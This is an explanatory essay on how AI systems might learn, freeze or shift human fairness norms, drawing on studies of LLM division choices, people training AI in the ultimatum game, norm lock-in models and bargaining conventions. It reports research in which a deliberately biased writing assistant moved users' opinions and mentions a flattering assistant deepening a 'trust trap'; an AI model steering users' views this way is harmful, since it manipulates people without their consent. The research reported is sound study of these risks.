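Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four models' answers to ten division problems with the answers people gave Herreiner and Puppe in 2007. Each problem states what several items are worth to each recipient and asks for the fairest division, which may leave some items unused. For example, three items might be worth 45, 20 and 35 to Ann, and 35, 40 and 25 to Ben.

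| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third item | First item | 35 | 35 | Equal values |
| First item | Second item | 45 | 40 | Neither envies the other |
| First and third items | Second item | 80 | 40 | Largest total |
| First item | Second and third items | 45 | 65 | Best result for the worse-off person |

Avoiding envy is the only one of these aims that needs no comparison rate, because each person judges both shares by their own values. If we doubled all of Ben's numbers, he and Ann would still not envy each other under the second division, but the first division would no longer be equal.

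People often preferred to give everyone equal value, whereas the models favoured divisions that avoided envy or wasted nothing. One problem had a single perfectly equal division, which about 33 per cent of people proposed. GPT-4o proposed it in one of its 100 answers, and the other models never did. The people's answers fit the proportional rule with equal indices if we treat the stated values as a common scale, but we cannot infer a rate from a model that only avoids envy.

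These preferences did not always hold. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60 per cent of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never did. According to the models' explanations, in the first test they had handed out items one by one to whoever valued them most, which rarely leads to equality. GPT-4o and Claude may therefore have failed to find an equal division that they would have chosen.

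Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, put newer models in the position of a recipient. They gave each model a share of pirate treasure and asked whether the share was acceptable or whether it would rather swap with another pirate. The same questions had gone to 150 people, and the models' answers matched theirs between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, matched 61 per cent of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4.

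The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did. Unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that helped someone else at their own expense. These differences persisted when Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings or refugees. When the researchers trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer and did not reproduce the range of views.

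*Outraged AI* (2025) reports a similar strictness in experiments on punishing unfair splits. People punished more as the split became more unequal. The models punished heavily even when the split was 16 and 14 instead of 15 each, and larger inequalities made little further difference. They also gave less weight than people did to what punishing would cost them. An AI that learned fairness from these models would treat a trivial inequality much like a serious one.

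Asking the models to describe their values would not be a reliable shortcut. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the average correlation between ten models' stated values and their choices in realistic scenarios was only 0.32. The correlation for people was not much higher, at 0.41.

### Choosing a life for oneself

The best evidence that models learn human trade-offs comes from choices about a person's own life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote 28 life stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They showed pairs of stories to 2,907 Americans and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, which could not have memorised the survey results because they were not yet public.

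GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.22. This is partly because the model was more consistent than people, who changed their answers about a quarter of the time when shown the same pair again. Abdel Haq and colleagues also calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job. The model's figures were within 50 per cent of the human ones, and the differences could have been due to chance.

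Human writing therefore seems to carry information about how much people value things, as well as what they value. These trade-offs are within one life, so they could help an AI estimate how much Ann and Ben would each gain from a longer life, but not how much Ann's gain should count against Ben's.

A small change to the experiment would bring it closer to measuring comparison rates. The respondents judged every life by their own tastes. Researchers could add each person's tastes to the story to elicit Harsanyi's empathetic preferences, then test whether a model gives the same answers as people.

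Two other findings limit what a designer could do with such a model. Telling GPT-5.4 about a respondent's age, family and attitudes didn't meaningfully improve the results. It seems to have learned what a typical American wants, which is of limited use to an AI that needs the rates of a particular community. Reasoning also made the model better at predicting which life people would choose, but made its trade-offs between income and other goods less like theirs. So if reasoning moves a model's rates between nationalities towards 1, the new rates may be more defensible, but we can't assume they are closer to the ones people use.

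### Learned norms, products of training or effects of the question

The rates between nationalities seem to come mostly from how the question was posed, which acted on associations the models picked up in training. Adding a neutral option removed GPT-4o's preference between countries, and describing the choice more clearly shrank the gaps. If GPT-4o had learned a firm rule that one Japanese life is worth ten American ones, neither change should have made so much difference.

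Training still plays a part. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text. Trhlik and colleagues found that context affected models from three countries, so they also suspect the original training text more than the later tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Comparing the same model before and after tuning would test this more directly.

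Developers can also change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Another language model played the citizens, using profiles from US census data, so the training passed on that model's predictions of what Americans think.

There is little evidence that the rates between nationalities are human norms. Mazeika and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. If GPT-4o had absorbed the norms of American writers, we would expect it to favour Americans, since people tend to give their own group more weight. A designer also cannot rely on prompts to extract a particular country's norms. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer opinion surveys as people from 15 countries would. Even with optimised prompts, the gap between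 the models' answers and real people's answers was almost twice the gap between people's answers in different countries.

To test whether a model has learned a rate from people, researchers would have to give the model and people the same choices. Each choice should state how much everyone would gain, make clear that only one side can be helped, and allow a neutral answer. The researchers should then describe the people in each choice in different words and place the choice in different tasks. If the rate stayed the same and matched the human answers, it would be reasonable to call it a learned norm. Until a rate passes such a test, a developer who wants nationality to carry no weight should state that as a rule and check that the model follows it in the tasks users give it.

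## How an AI that learns fairness norms also changes them

A rate that passes such a test can still go out of date once an AI acts on it. Social indices already shift when people's options change. An AI also shifts them, because people behave differently when they know it is learning from them, and those who use it take on some of its views.

### People demand more fairness when they are training an AI

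For *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people online to play the responder in the ultimatum game. Each person answered 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from other people and half from an AI. The researchers told about half the participants that an AI would learn from their answers and that they would face it in a later session. These participants saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. Participants received 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them 15 cents at most.

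The people training an AI refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more.

These participants may only have wanted better offers for themselves in the later session. In a second experiment, with 339 people, the researchers therefore added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Treiman and colleagues think people want AI to be fair, but they suggest participants may also have hoped others would do the same for them.

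The change in behaviour outlasted the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same basic result. When the researchers invited participants back and told them their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one kept refusing more unfair offers. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the return session came two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. In one experiment, the researchers also removed the webcam icon in case people were reacting to feeling watched, and the effect remained.

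Later experiments set fairness against self-interest. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers they or others would make in a later session. To earn the most money, they should have accepted every offer, which would have paid more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers. They still refused unfair offers, so the researchers think people train an AI mostly by intuition.

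An AI that learns from people who know they are training it may learn a norm they don't otherwise follow. Suppose Ann proposes how to split $10 with Ben, who normally accepts as little as $3 but refuses anything below $4 when he is training an AI. If the AI treats the lowest share he accepts as his community's norm, it will estimate the ratio of Ann's share to Ben's at 1.5 ($6 to $4) instead of 2.3 ($7 to $3).

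A designer might prefer the lower figure, because it shows how Ben wants an AI to behave. But an AI that has to fit in with what people do needs the higher one. Treiman gives the example of drivers in St. Louis, who often run short yellow lights. If they drove with special care while training a self-driving car, the car would learn to stop at lights where the driver behind expects it to keep going.

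Other features of the setting can make people less demanding. The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* describes a study at University College Dublin in which people accepted 10 cents out of a dollar more often when they believed that the offer came from an AI. Treiman and colleagues found no such difference in 2023. They suggest that the human partners in their study may have been too anonymous to provoke anger, because they appeared only as silhouettes. An AI may therefore get different estimates of a norm depending on whether it makes offers itself, watches people deal with each other, or tells them that it is watching.

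### AI suggestions can change what people think

The best recent evidence that AI can also change people's views comes from *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about a public issue such as the death penalty, standardised tests in education or voting rights for felons. As they wrote, an AI assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side.

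In a survey after the task, participants' views had moved towards the assistant's. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. For someone who would otherwise have been in the middle of the scale, that is a quarter of the way to an assistant at one end. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that the suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments on the same side.

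The researchers made this assistant biased on purpose. They also surveyed people right after the task, so the results cannot show how long the change lasts. The experiments measured views on policy, not how people weigh Ann's gain against Ben's. But they show that an AI can change people's views on contested moral questions without trying to argue with them.

### The lock-in hypothesis

If people and an AI learn from each other, they may keep confirming each other's views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop reduces the variety of people's beliefs and can eventually make a false belief permanent.

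In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each person gets some new but imperfect evidence. The AI combines everybody's estimates and announces the result, which people combine with their own evidence. People treat the announcement as independent information, although it already contains their earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice.

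The effect depends on how many people there are and how much they and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are 100 people, and the AI and each person give each other's confidence a weight of 0.1. One unit of confidence in each person becomes 10 units in the AI (100 × 0.1) and comes back to each person as 1 unit (10 × 0.1). If both weights are 0.2, each unit comes back as 4. Confidence then grows so quickly that accidental errors in the early evidence outweigh everything people observe later, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If both weights are 0.05, each unit comes back as 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth.

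The model has to be adapted before it applies to comparison rates, because there may be no true rate for people to discover. We could replace the truth with the rate that people would reach from their dealings with each other. The model would then describe a community that becomes increasingly certain of a rate that its members' experience does not support. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, so a large population does not automatically pass the threshold.

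They then simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano each held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented the summary as an expert view, and the hundred copies then updated their own. On all four topics tested, the opinions converged near one extreme or the other. On one topic, the average rose from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to about 0.9. But the copies received no new evidence between rounds, and they followed instructions about how much to trust the expert. Language models may also defer to an expert more readily than people do.

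The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues picked out ideas related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied they were. If the loop exists, the variety of ideas should start to fall faster whenever a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements they could study.

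Other results are mixed. Over the whole year, the variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, they estimated that updates reduced variety on all six measures, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant. Something else may have changed at about the time of an update, and people may raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot without holding fewer moral views. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and ask for randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

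### A small model of a changing norm

A simple illustration can show how much an AI might slow a norm's change. Suppose that founders of a business get twice as much as newcomers, so the rate is 2. Conditions then change, and without an AI people would gradually settle on equal shares, a rate of 1. In each period, people close 10 per cent of the gap between their current rate and this settling point. They also move 30 per cent of the way towards the AI's rate:

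new rate = old rate + 0.1 × (settling point − old rate) + 0.3 × (AI's rate − old rate)

The percentages are invented. The AI starts with a rate of 2, and its developers either keep that rate fixed or retrain the AI each period on the previous period's norm.

| Periods since the change | No AI | AI retrained each period | Frozen AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.59 | 1.66 | 1.77 |
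| 10 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.75 |

With a frozen AI, people's rate stops at 1.75. There, the settling point of 1 pulls it down by 10 per cent of 0.75 each period, and the AI's rate of 2 pulls it up by 30 per cent of 0.25. Both pulls equal 0.075, so people's rate stays permanently three quarters of the way from the settling point to the AI's rate.

A retrained AI only pulls people back towards where they were one period earlier. In the first period, people move from 2 to 1.9. In the second, the settling point pulls them down by 0.09 and the AI, which is still at 2, pulls them up by 0.03, so they reach 1.84. If people stopped moving, the AI would catch up with them and its pull would disappear, while the pull of the settling point would continue. The rate can therefore stop changing only at the settling point. The gap between the two eventually shrinks by about 7.5 per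 cent a period, instead of the 10 per cent it would shrink without the AI's pull.

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the same equations in a broader model where each person has a personal AI assistant. They also consider a settling point that keeps moving. By their formula, people with the percentages above would trail that point by 13 periods' worth of movement if the AI is retrained every period, and by 10 without AI.

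### When retraining does not prevent lock-in

The reassuring result for retraining depends on the AI learning the current norm accurately. Suppose people who know they are training it always give answers 0.05 away from the rate they follow. People then end up 0.15 away from the settling point, three times the error, because each round of training starts from a norm that the last error has shifted. A frozen AI with the same error would move them by less than 0.04. So if the behaviour that Treiman and colleagues found is common, frequent retraining could spread it to people's dealings with each other.

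Retraining also fails to protect a group whose norm differs from the average. Suppose that one society would settle on a rate of 2 and another on 1, and that both use an AI trained on the average of their norms. The average stays at 1.5, but the two societies end up at about 1.63 and 1.38, which is only a quarter of the original difference. If nine-tenths of the users belong to the second society, the average is 1.1. The first society's rate then falls from 2 to about 1.33, while the second's rises only to about 1.08.

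In the model, people also never lose their tendency to move towards the settling point. In practice, a norm often changes because a minority objects to it, and an AI that repeats the majority's view may discourage them. If the 10 per cent pull weakens by a fifth in every period as objectors fall silent, the rate stops at about 1.68 even though the AI is retrained each time. Similarly, the AI in Qiu and colleagues' model can cause lock-in even though it learns from people in every round, because new evidence affects people less and less as they grow more confident.

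Finally, the settling point may depend on what people already do. Laws and contracts usually follow existing practice, so an AI that keeps people attached to an old norm can also delay the institutional changes that would have pushed them towards a new one. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions close 10 per cent of their gap to current practice in each period, and the other percentages are the ones used above, the formula from Tomašev and colleagues implies that norms change at half the speed of the outside pressure without an AI, and at 43 per cent of that speed with an AI that is retrained every period. If the AI closes only a tenth of its own gap to the norm each time it is retrained, the figure falls to 20 per cent.

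### Slower change is sometimes better, and AI can also speed it up

Some delay in changing the AI's rate is useful. On Binmore's account, a fairness norm works because everybody expects the same answer, and people who share food or take turns would argue more often if the answer kept changing. An AI that changes its rate gradually gives partners time to adjust and prevents a brief panic from changing the norm. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an AI staying close to people's existing values provides consistency when conditions are stable or change very slowly.

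The same influence can also speed up reform. If the AI in the small model had used a rate of 1 from the start, people would have closed 40 per cent of the remaining gap in each period, and half the original gap would have closed in two periods instead of seven. There is some evidence that AI can shift mistaken beliefs for longer than one session. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

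An AI might also help people abandon a norm they already want to change. The Chinese rice growers described earlier shared their harvests equally, although many preferred to reward labour and thought others did too. An AI that asked them privately what they preferred and reported the result could make it easier to switch, without having to push them towards any rate of its own.

An AI may speed up changes that aren't improvements, and a developer who sets the AI's rate ahead of the norm has to know where the norm should go. If the developer chooses 0.5 when people would have settled on 1, a frozen AI will leave them at about 0.63. The present norm isn't necessarily a safe choice either, since it may not deserve preserving.

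### What might prevent lock-in

The table uses the small model to compare the effects that different training data would have. Each row has the same two pulls on people, and the last column shows how fast the gap eventually shrinks.

| What the AI's rate comes from | Share of the gap closed per period |
|---|---|
| Last period's norm, updated every period | 7.5% |
| Last period's norm, updated every 5 periods | 4.8% |
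| Last period's norm, updated every 10 periods | 2.8% |
| One-tenth people's behaviour, nine-tenths the AI's own earlier rate | 2.1% |
| People whom the AI does not influence | 10% |
| A forecast that repeats the norm's last change | 10.4% |

Re-estimating the rate regularly is the simplest remedy, but most of its benefit disappears if the developer waits too long, and it doesn't correct errors that recur in every round. The developer also can't rely on users to complain when the AI is out of date. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people stop using an assistant when it disagrees with them, so they keep using one that has become outdated along with them. The researchers call this a trust trap and add that a flattering assistant would make it harder to escape.

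Keeping the data free of AI influence works better in the model. If the AI learns only from people it does not affect, its users follow the same path as those people, one period behind. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the long-run variety of a recommendation system's suggestions depends on how much of its data comes from users' own choices rather than from AI agents acting for them.

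The hard part is finding people whom AI hasn't affected. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) objects that remedies of this kind depend on a human baseline free of AI, which may no longer exist. Filtering out AI-written text would not solve the problem, because AI may already have changed what people write and do on their own. A developer could keep the AI out of some communities and compare their norms with those of communities that use it, but the two groups would have to stay fairly separate.

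Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that people will change their behaviour, perhaps for days afterwards, if the developer tells them that an AI is learning from it. Not telling them would mean using their behaviour without their consent. It might be better to ask people openly how they want the AI to divide things, and to measure separately, also with their permission, how they divide things among themselves when no AI will learn from it. The difference between the two would give a rough estimate of the error that retraining would otherwise multiply.

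Preserving dissent means recording the range of rates that people hold as well as the average. In the example of the two societies, separate local rates would let each society settle on the rate it would have reached alone. Within one society, the AI could tell users that a minority disagrees and what rate that minority favours. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which groups of AI models alone lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better. Nobody in these studies tried to preserve minority views about fairness.

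A developer can also reduce the AI's influence, for example by letting people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. If people moved only 10 per cent of the way towards the AI's rate instead of 30, a frozen AI would preserve half the gap instead of three quarters, and a repeated training error of 0.05 would shift people by 0.05 instead of 0.15. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically weakening the influence and updating the AI faster when users' values no longer fit their circumstances. This worked in their simulations, where the program had access to the values that did fit. A real AI would have to estimate those values, and they warn that rapid adjustment could make the AI swing back and forth.

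The remaining approach is to learn how norms change and anticipate the next step. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries. Language models trained on each century's texts stand in for the people of that time. An AI must then track the models' values from one century to the next, predict later values, or interact with models that it also influences. The score for the last task is how closely the models' values come to match those of later centuries.

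The researchers compared repeated re-estimation with forecasting, which projects recent changes forward. The best versions of the two approaches scored within about 1 per cent of each other on all three tasks. Forecasting was slightly ahead on the task where influence ran both ways, by 38.96 to 38.65, and re-estimation was slightly ahead on the other two. With one common training method, forecasting left the AI unable to follow instructions on the two-way task, so the researchers could not score it.

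They describe the results as exploratory. Nearly all the texts were in English, and the models could reflect changes in values only to a limited extent. The test also did not measure comparison rates. Even so, its results give no reason yet to prefer forecasting to regular re-estimation, and forecasting has a drawback that the scores do not capture. When people move towards the AI's rate, a forecast can partly bring about the norm it predicts, and the developer may mistake this for proof that the forecast was right.

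## Whether unequal conventions can justify the weights learned from them

An AI could keep its comparison rate up to date and still copy a norm that exists only because one group once had less to lose than another. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science, and several colleagues have modelled how such norms can arise between groups whose members have the same needs, tastes and abilities.

### How two groups come to divide things unequally

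LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, simulate people who meet in pairs to divide a resource worth 10. Each person demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands total 10 or less, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise, each gets only their fallback payoff. As long as fallbacks are below 4, three outcomes are stable: both people demand 5, or either one demands 6 and the other 4. Neither person would then change their demand alone, because asking for more would leave them with the fallback and asking for less would get them less.

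Within a single group, equal division usually prevails because only a demand for half works whoever one meets. O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* that two people who both demand 60 per cent cannot agree, and two who both demand 40 per cent waste part of the resource.

Equal division loses this advantage once people can see which of two groups a stranger belongs to. If everyone in Ann's group demands 6 from Ben's group, and everyone in Ben's group demands 4, they waste nothing and never fail to agree. The people in the simulations can reach this unequal split without any ill will. Each remembers the last few demands that members of the other group made, and chooses the demand that would have got them the most in response.

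A better fallback helps because it makes demanding more less risky. Suppose Ben expects people from Ann's group to demand either 5 or 6. If he demands 4, he is sure to get it. If he demands 5, he gets 5 from someone who also demands 5, but only his fallback, d, from someone who demands 6. Demanding 5 therefore gets him more on average than demanding 4 if the chance of meeting a demand for 5 is higher than (4 − d)/(5 − d).

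| Ben's fallback | Chance of meeting a demand for 5 that makes holding out worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 80% |
| 2 | Above 67% |
| 3 | Above 50% |
| 4 | Any chance at all |

People with good fallbacks keep making firm demands for longer, and the other group learns to ask for less. In the simulations, a group whose fallback improves becomes more likely to end up with 6 and less likely to get 4. Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, find similar effects in models of academics sharing the work and credit for a project. The weaker partner can get a worse deal when the other has less to lose if the project fails, already has a more successful career, or has more to gain from working alone.

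A whole group can gain an advantage even if only a few of its members have the better fallback. In one of LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations, each group had five members, and a single powerful one made the whole group more likely to get the larger share, because the other group applied what it had learned from that person to every member. In another version, people met at random for 100 rounds and then stayed with one partner. With a fallback of 4.5, 90 per cent of the powerful members ended up demanding 6. So did 31 per cent of the other members of their group, about twice as many as when nobody was powerful. A convention can also leave a powerful member of the disadvantaged group with the smaller share. LaCroix and O'Connor compare this with the finding that women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework.

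The models are highly idealised, and LaCroix and O'Connor think it unlikely that real conventions evolve by these processes alone. So we cannot infer from the simulations where any particular convention came from. But the simulations show that a stable, widely followed division need not contain any information about who needs or deserves more.

### What an AI would learn from a 60:40 convention

Suppose that Ann's group and Ben's have settled on a split of 6 units to 4, and that every unit is worth the same to everybody. An AI that watches them, assumes the proportional rule and measures gains from zero will infer that Ann's social index is 1.5 times Ben's and divide the next 100 units 60 to 40. That ratio describes the convention correctly, but the AI will apply it even to a pair in which neither person has a fallback.

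The same division also fits equal indices. Suppose Ann could get 20 of every 100 units without an agreement, while Ben could get nothing. Each then gains 40 from the agreement. An AI that knew about Ann's fallback could therefore conclude that the community weights the two equally.

The two readings give different divisions if Ann loses her fallback. Equal indices would then give each person 50, whereas a stored ratio of 1.5 would still give Ann 60. Binmore expects people's own indices to adjust eventually to such a change in bargaining power, but the AI's stored ratio would preserve Ann's advantage after its original cause had gone. While Ann keeps her fallback, though, equal indices also give her 60, so bargaining power can still affect the division through the status quo even if a designer removes it from the indices.

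### Past power and lowered expectations

The obvious objection to copying the ratio is that a convention can explain why Ann gets more without justifying it. LaCroix and O'Connor mention the rule that once made Black passengers in America sit at the back of the bus. An AI trained on where passengers sat would have predicted the next passenger's seat very well, but its accuracy would not have justified the rule. An AI that keeps using a 60 to 40 split can also add to the advantage it learned from, because, as O'Connor points out, a larger share today can improve a group's bargaining position later.

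The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people at the bottom of a society may adapt to their situation, partly to survive. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, argues that this is a problem for Binmore, because social evolution forms the empathetic preferences that his theory uses to compare people. Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to keep status out of the principles of justice, but the people behind Binmore's veil bring preferences that status may already have shaped.

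Adaptation could mislead an AI. Suppose Ann is used to getting 60 units and Ben 40, and each rates their satisfaction at 8 out of 10. If both got 50, Ann's rating would fall to 5 and Ben's would rise to 8.5. An AI that treated these ratings as utilities would recommend keeping the convention, because Ann would lose more from equal shares than Ben would gain. But those ratings depend on expectations that Ann and Ben learned from the convention.

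Nobody's preferences adapt in the simulations. Ben would always rather have 5, and he demands 4 because he would lose more by holding out. But an observer would see the same behaviour if Ben were content with 4, thought a split of 6 and 4 was fair, or resented it. People's acceptance of a convention is therefore poor evidence of what they think about it.

Critics of Sen reply that it is presumptuous to tell people that their wishes are not their own. IEA's *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, from a British free-market think tank, compares Sen's argument to the view that people who choose fatty food do not really prefer it. An AI that overrules what Ben says he wants runs the risk of being presumptuous. The risk is smaller if the AI lets Ben decide what to do with his share but does not treat his low expectations as a reason to shrink it. Even then, the AI would sometimes have to guess whether Ben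 has adapted to having little or just has modest tastes.

### Binmore's concession and his reply

Binmore, who holds that standards of comparison reflect a society's power structure, grants much of this. He accepts that one might wish the standards were different, and he does not claim they are morally correct. He says that nobody, himself included, has a source of moral authority to appeal to.

Binmore replies that preaching about better comparisons achieves little. He argues that people will not consent to a reform on grounds of fairness if its burdens and benefits seem unfair to them by established custom. He suggests, for example, that calling for the abolition of slavery in the ancient world would have been pointless when a thinker like Aristotle could regard foreigners as slaves by nature. In his view, reformers should first work out which arrangements they could bring about, and only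 then ask which is best.

This is advice about what reformers can achieve, so a developer could follow it and still reject the ratio of 1.5. It also assumes that people's habits match their sense of fairness, which was not true of many of the Chinese rice growers described earlier.

A convention can survive simply because whoever abandons it first loses out. In the game with demands of 4, 5 and 6 and no fallbacks, Ben loses by demanding 5 until more than four-fifths of Ann's group have stopped demanding 6. Ann's group is easier to move, because once more than one in six of Ben's group hold out for 5, a demand for 6 succeeds less than five times in six. It then earns less than 5 on average, so Ann does better to demand 5. A fairly small minority of Ben's group could therefore overturn the convention, but its members would get nothing from most of their bargains in the meantime.

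An AI that assigns both shares could move everybody to 50 and 50 at once, without any failed bargains. It could therefore make some reforms that Binmore's reformers could not. Ann might still stop using the AI, because she would lose 10 units. Her ability to leave would then be the obstacle to the reform, and the developer should not mistake it for a shared belief that she deserves more.

Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's candour about power also leaves his theory vulnerable to moral scepticism. People who learn that their beliefs about fairness come from past power relations may see no reason to keep trusting those beliefs. Hédoin finds more promise in accounts that emphasise the reasons for establishing a convention. On such an account, an AI would need to know why a community divides things 60 to 40, and a record of past divisions would not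 be enough.

### Norms for small matters in large institutions

Binmore says that our sense of fairness did not evolve for use at the scale of a nation state. He would still like reformers to use the original position for large social questions, provided they use it the way people already do for small ones. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy* (2025), thinks this goes against Binmore's own warnings about generalising from small groups. He also objects that Binmore barely compares fairness with the other ways large societies coordinate, such as prices, laws and chains of command. In a disaster, for instance, people usually rely on someone being in charge.

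Ślepowroński's remedy is for local communities to use fairness norms to share things among themselves, and for larger institutions to handle the tasks those norms don't suit. Everyone would keep certain basic rights, including the right to leave, so that local ideas of fairness could not harden into something like a caste system.

An AI that serves many households can turn a small, local inequality into a large one. Suppose that a household assistant learns from its users' habits to divide 20 hours of weekly housework into 12 for one partner and 8 for the other. In one home this is a small matter that the couple can discuss. If ten million couples accept the same default, one group of people does 40 million more hours of housework a week than the other. A single company also controls the rule, though none of the couples agreed to either outcome.

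Whether an AI may rely on an everyday norm should therefore depend mainly on how many people the same rule governs and whether they can easily change it or do without it, not on the size of each decision. The household assistant could meet Ślepowroński's concern by asking each couple to set their own division, with no default. An AI that allocates hospital beds for a whole country can't let each person set their own rule, so it needs one that somebody has openly chosen and can be made to defend.

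Fairness norms can do harm even when they are kept local. O'Connor's models cover small dealings between pairs of people, the same setting in which Binmore thinks fairness evolved, and they still produce lasting disadvantage. Switching to another way of coordinating would still require a comparison rate. An AI that gives a scarce resource to the highest bidder counts every dollar equally, so it gives more influence to people who have more money.

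### What could make a learned weight legitimate

A developer who wanted to keep the ratio of 1.5 could argue that it accurately reflects people's welfare, that people endorse it on reflection, that a fair procedure produced it, or that it promotes stability.

The learned ratio would be accurate only if it depended on how much people need or gain, and not on their fallbacks. The developer could test this with cases where needs differ but fallbacks are the same, and cases where the reverse is true. In the 60:40 example, the learned ratio fails this test because needs are equal. Outside such examples, the developer would also need evidence that is less distorted by adaptation than satisfaction ratings are, such as data on people's health or sleep.

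Some comparisons are fairly easy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who would become severely ill if the first did not wear one. But the paper argues that any comparison between people needs a moral justification, which a theory of utility cannot provide. Even if accurate measurements showed how much Ben gains from another 10 units, the developer would still have to justify how much his gain should count.

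Endorsement on reflection would require people in both groups to accept the ratio after learning where it came from and what the alternatives are. Ben has always settled for 4, but that would not count as acceptance because he had little choice. His answer to a direct question would also be weak evidence if he depended on Ann and she could see it. The developer would have to ask people privately and protect them from any consequences of their answers. If Ann then endorsed 1.5 and Ben endorsed 1, the ratio would fail the test, however many people like Ann there were.

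A fair procedure would give the people affected a real say in setting the ratio and a way to challenge it afterwards. The 60:40 convention grew out of thousands of separate encounters, so nobody had such a say. The developer could put the ratio to a panel, much as the food charity's researchers consulted staff and recipients, but the ratio's authority would then come from the panel's decision rather than from an AI having learned it.

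Negotiation can also reproduce the old ratio. If Ann's group could get 20 units without the AI while Ben's could get nothing, the Nash bargaining solution again splits 100 units 60 to 40. A fair procedure would have to keep that difference from affecting the split, perhaps by guaranteeing both groups the same basic service if the talks fail.

A norm is stable only if people would go on following it willingly, without the AI maintaining it. Stability has some value because people plan around what they expect to receive. But 60:40, 50:50 and 40:60 are all stable in the simulations, so stability is not a reason to prefer one of them. At most, it is a reason to announce a change in advance or make it gradually.

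The only argument for the ratio of 1.5 is that it is stable. Other learned weights could be much easier to justify. If households generally let ill members do less of the work, the practice reflects a real difference in need, and most people would probably defend it whether or not they were ill themselves. An AI could reasonably learn from that practice, though its developers would still have to give people a way to object.

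### Agreed norms instead of added-up preferences

Some researchers would rather not build an AI around a sum of preferences. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that an AI should do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find such principles hard to put into practice. They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

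In one of their examples, a language model can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having it, but adding up their answers would measure their enjoyment, not whether the model ought to write the stories. An agreed norm could instead give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, people who share a computer could agree to take turns unless one of them has an urgent deadline, and the AI could apply this rule without estimating anyone's utility.

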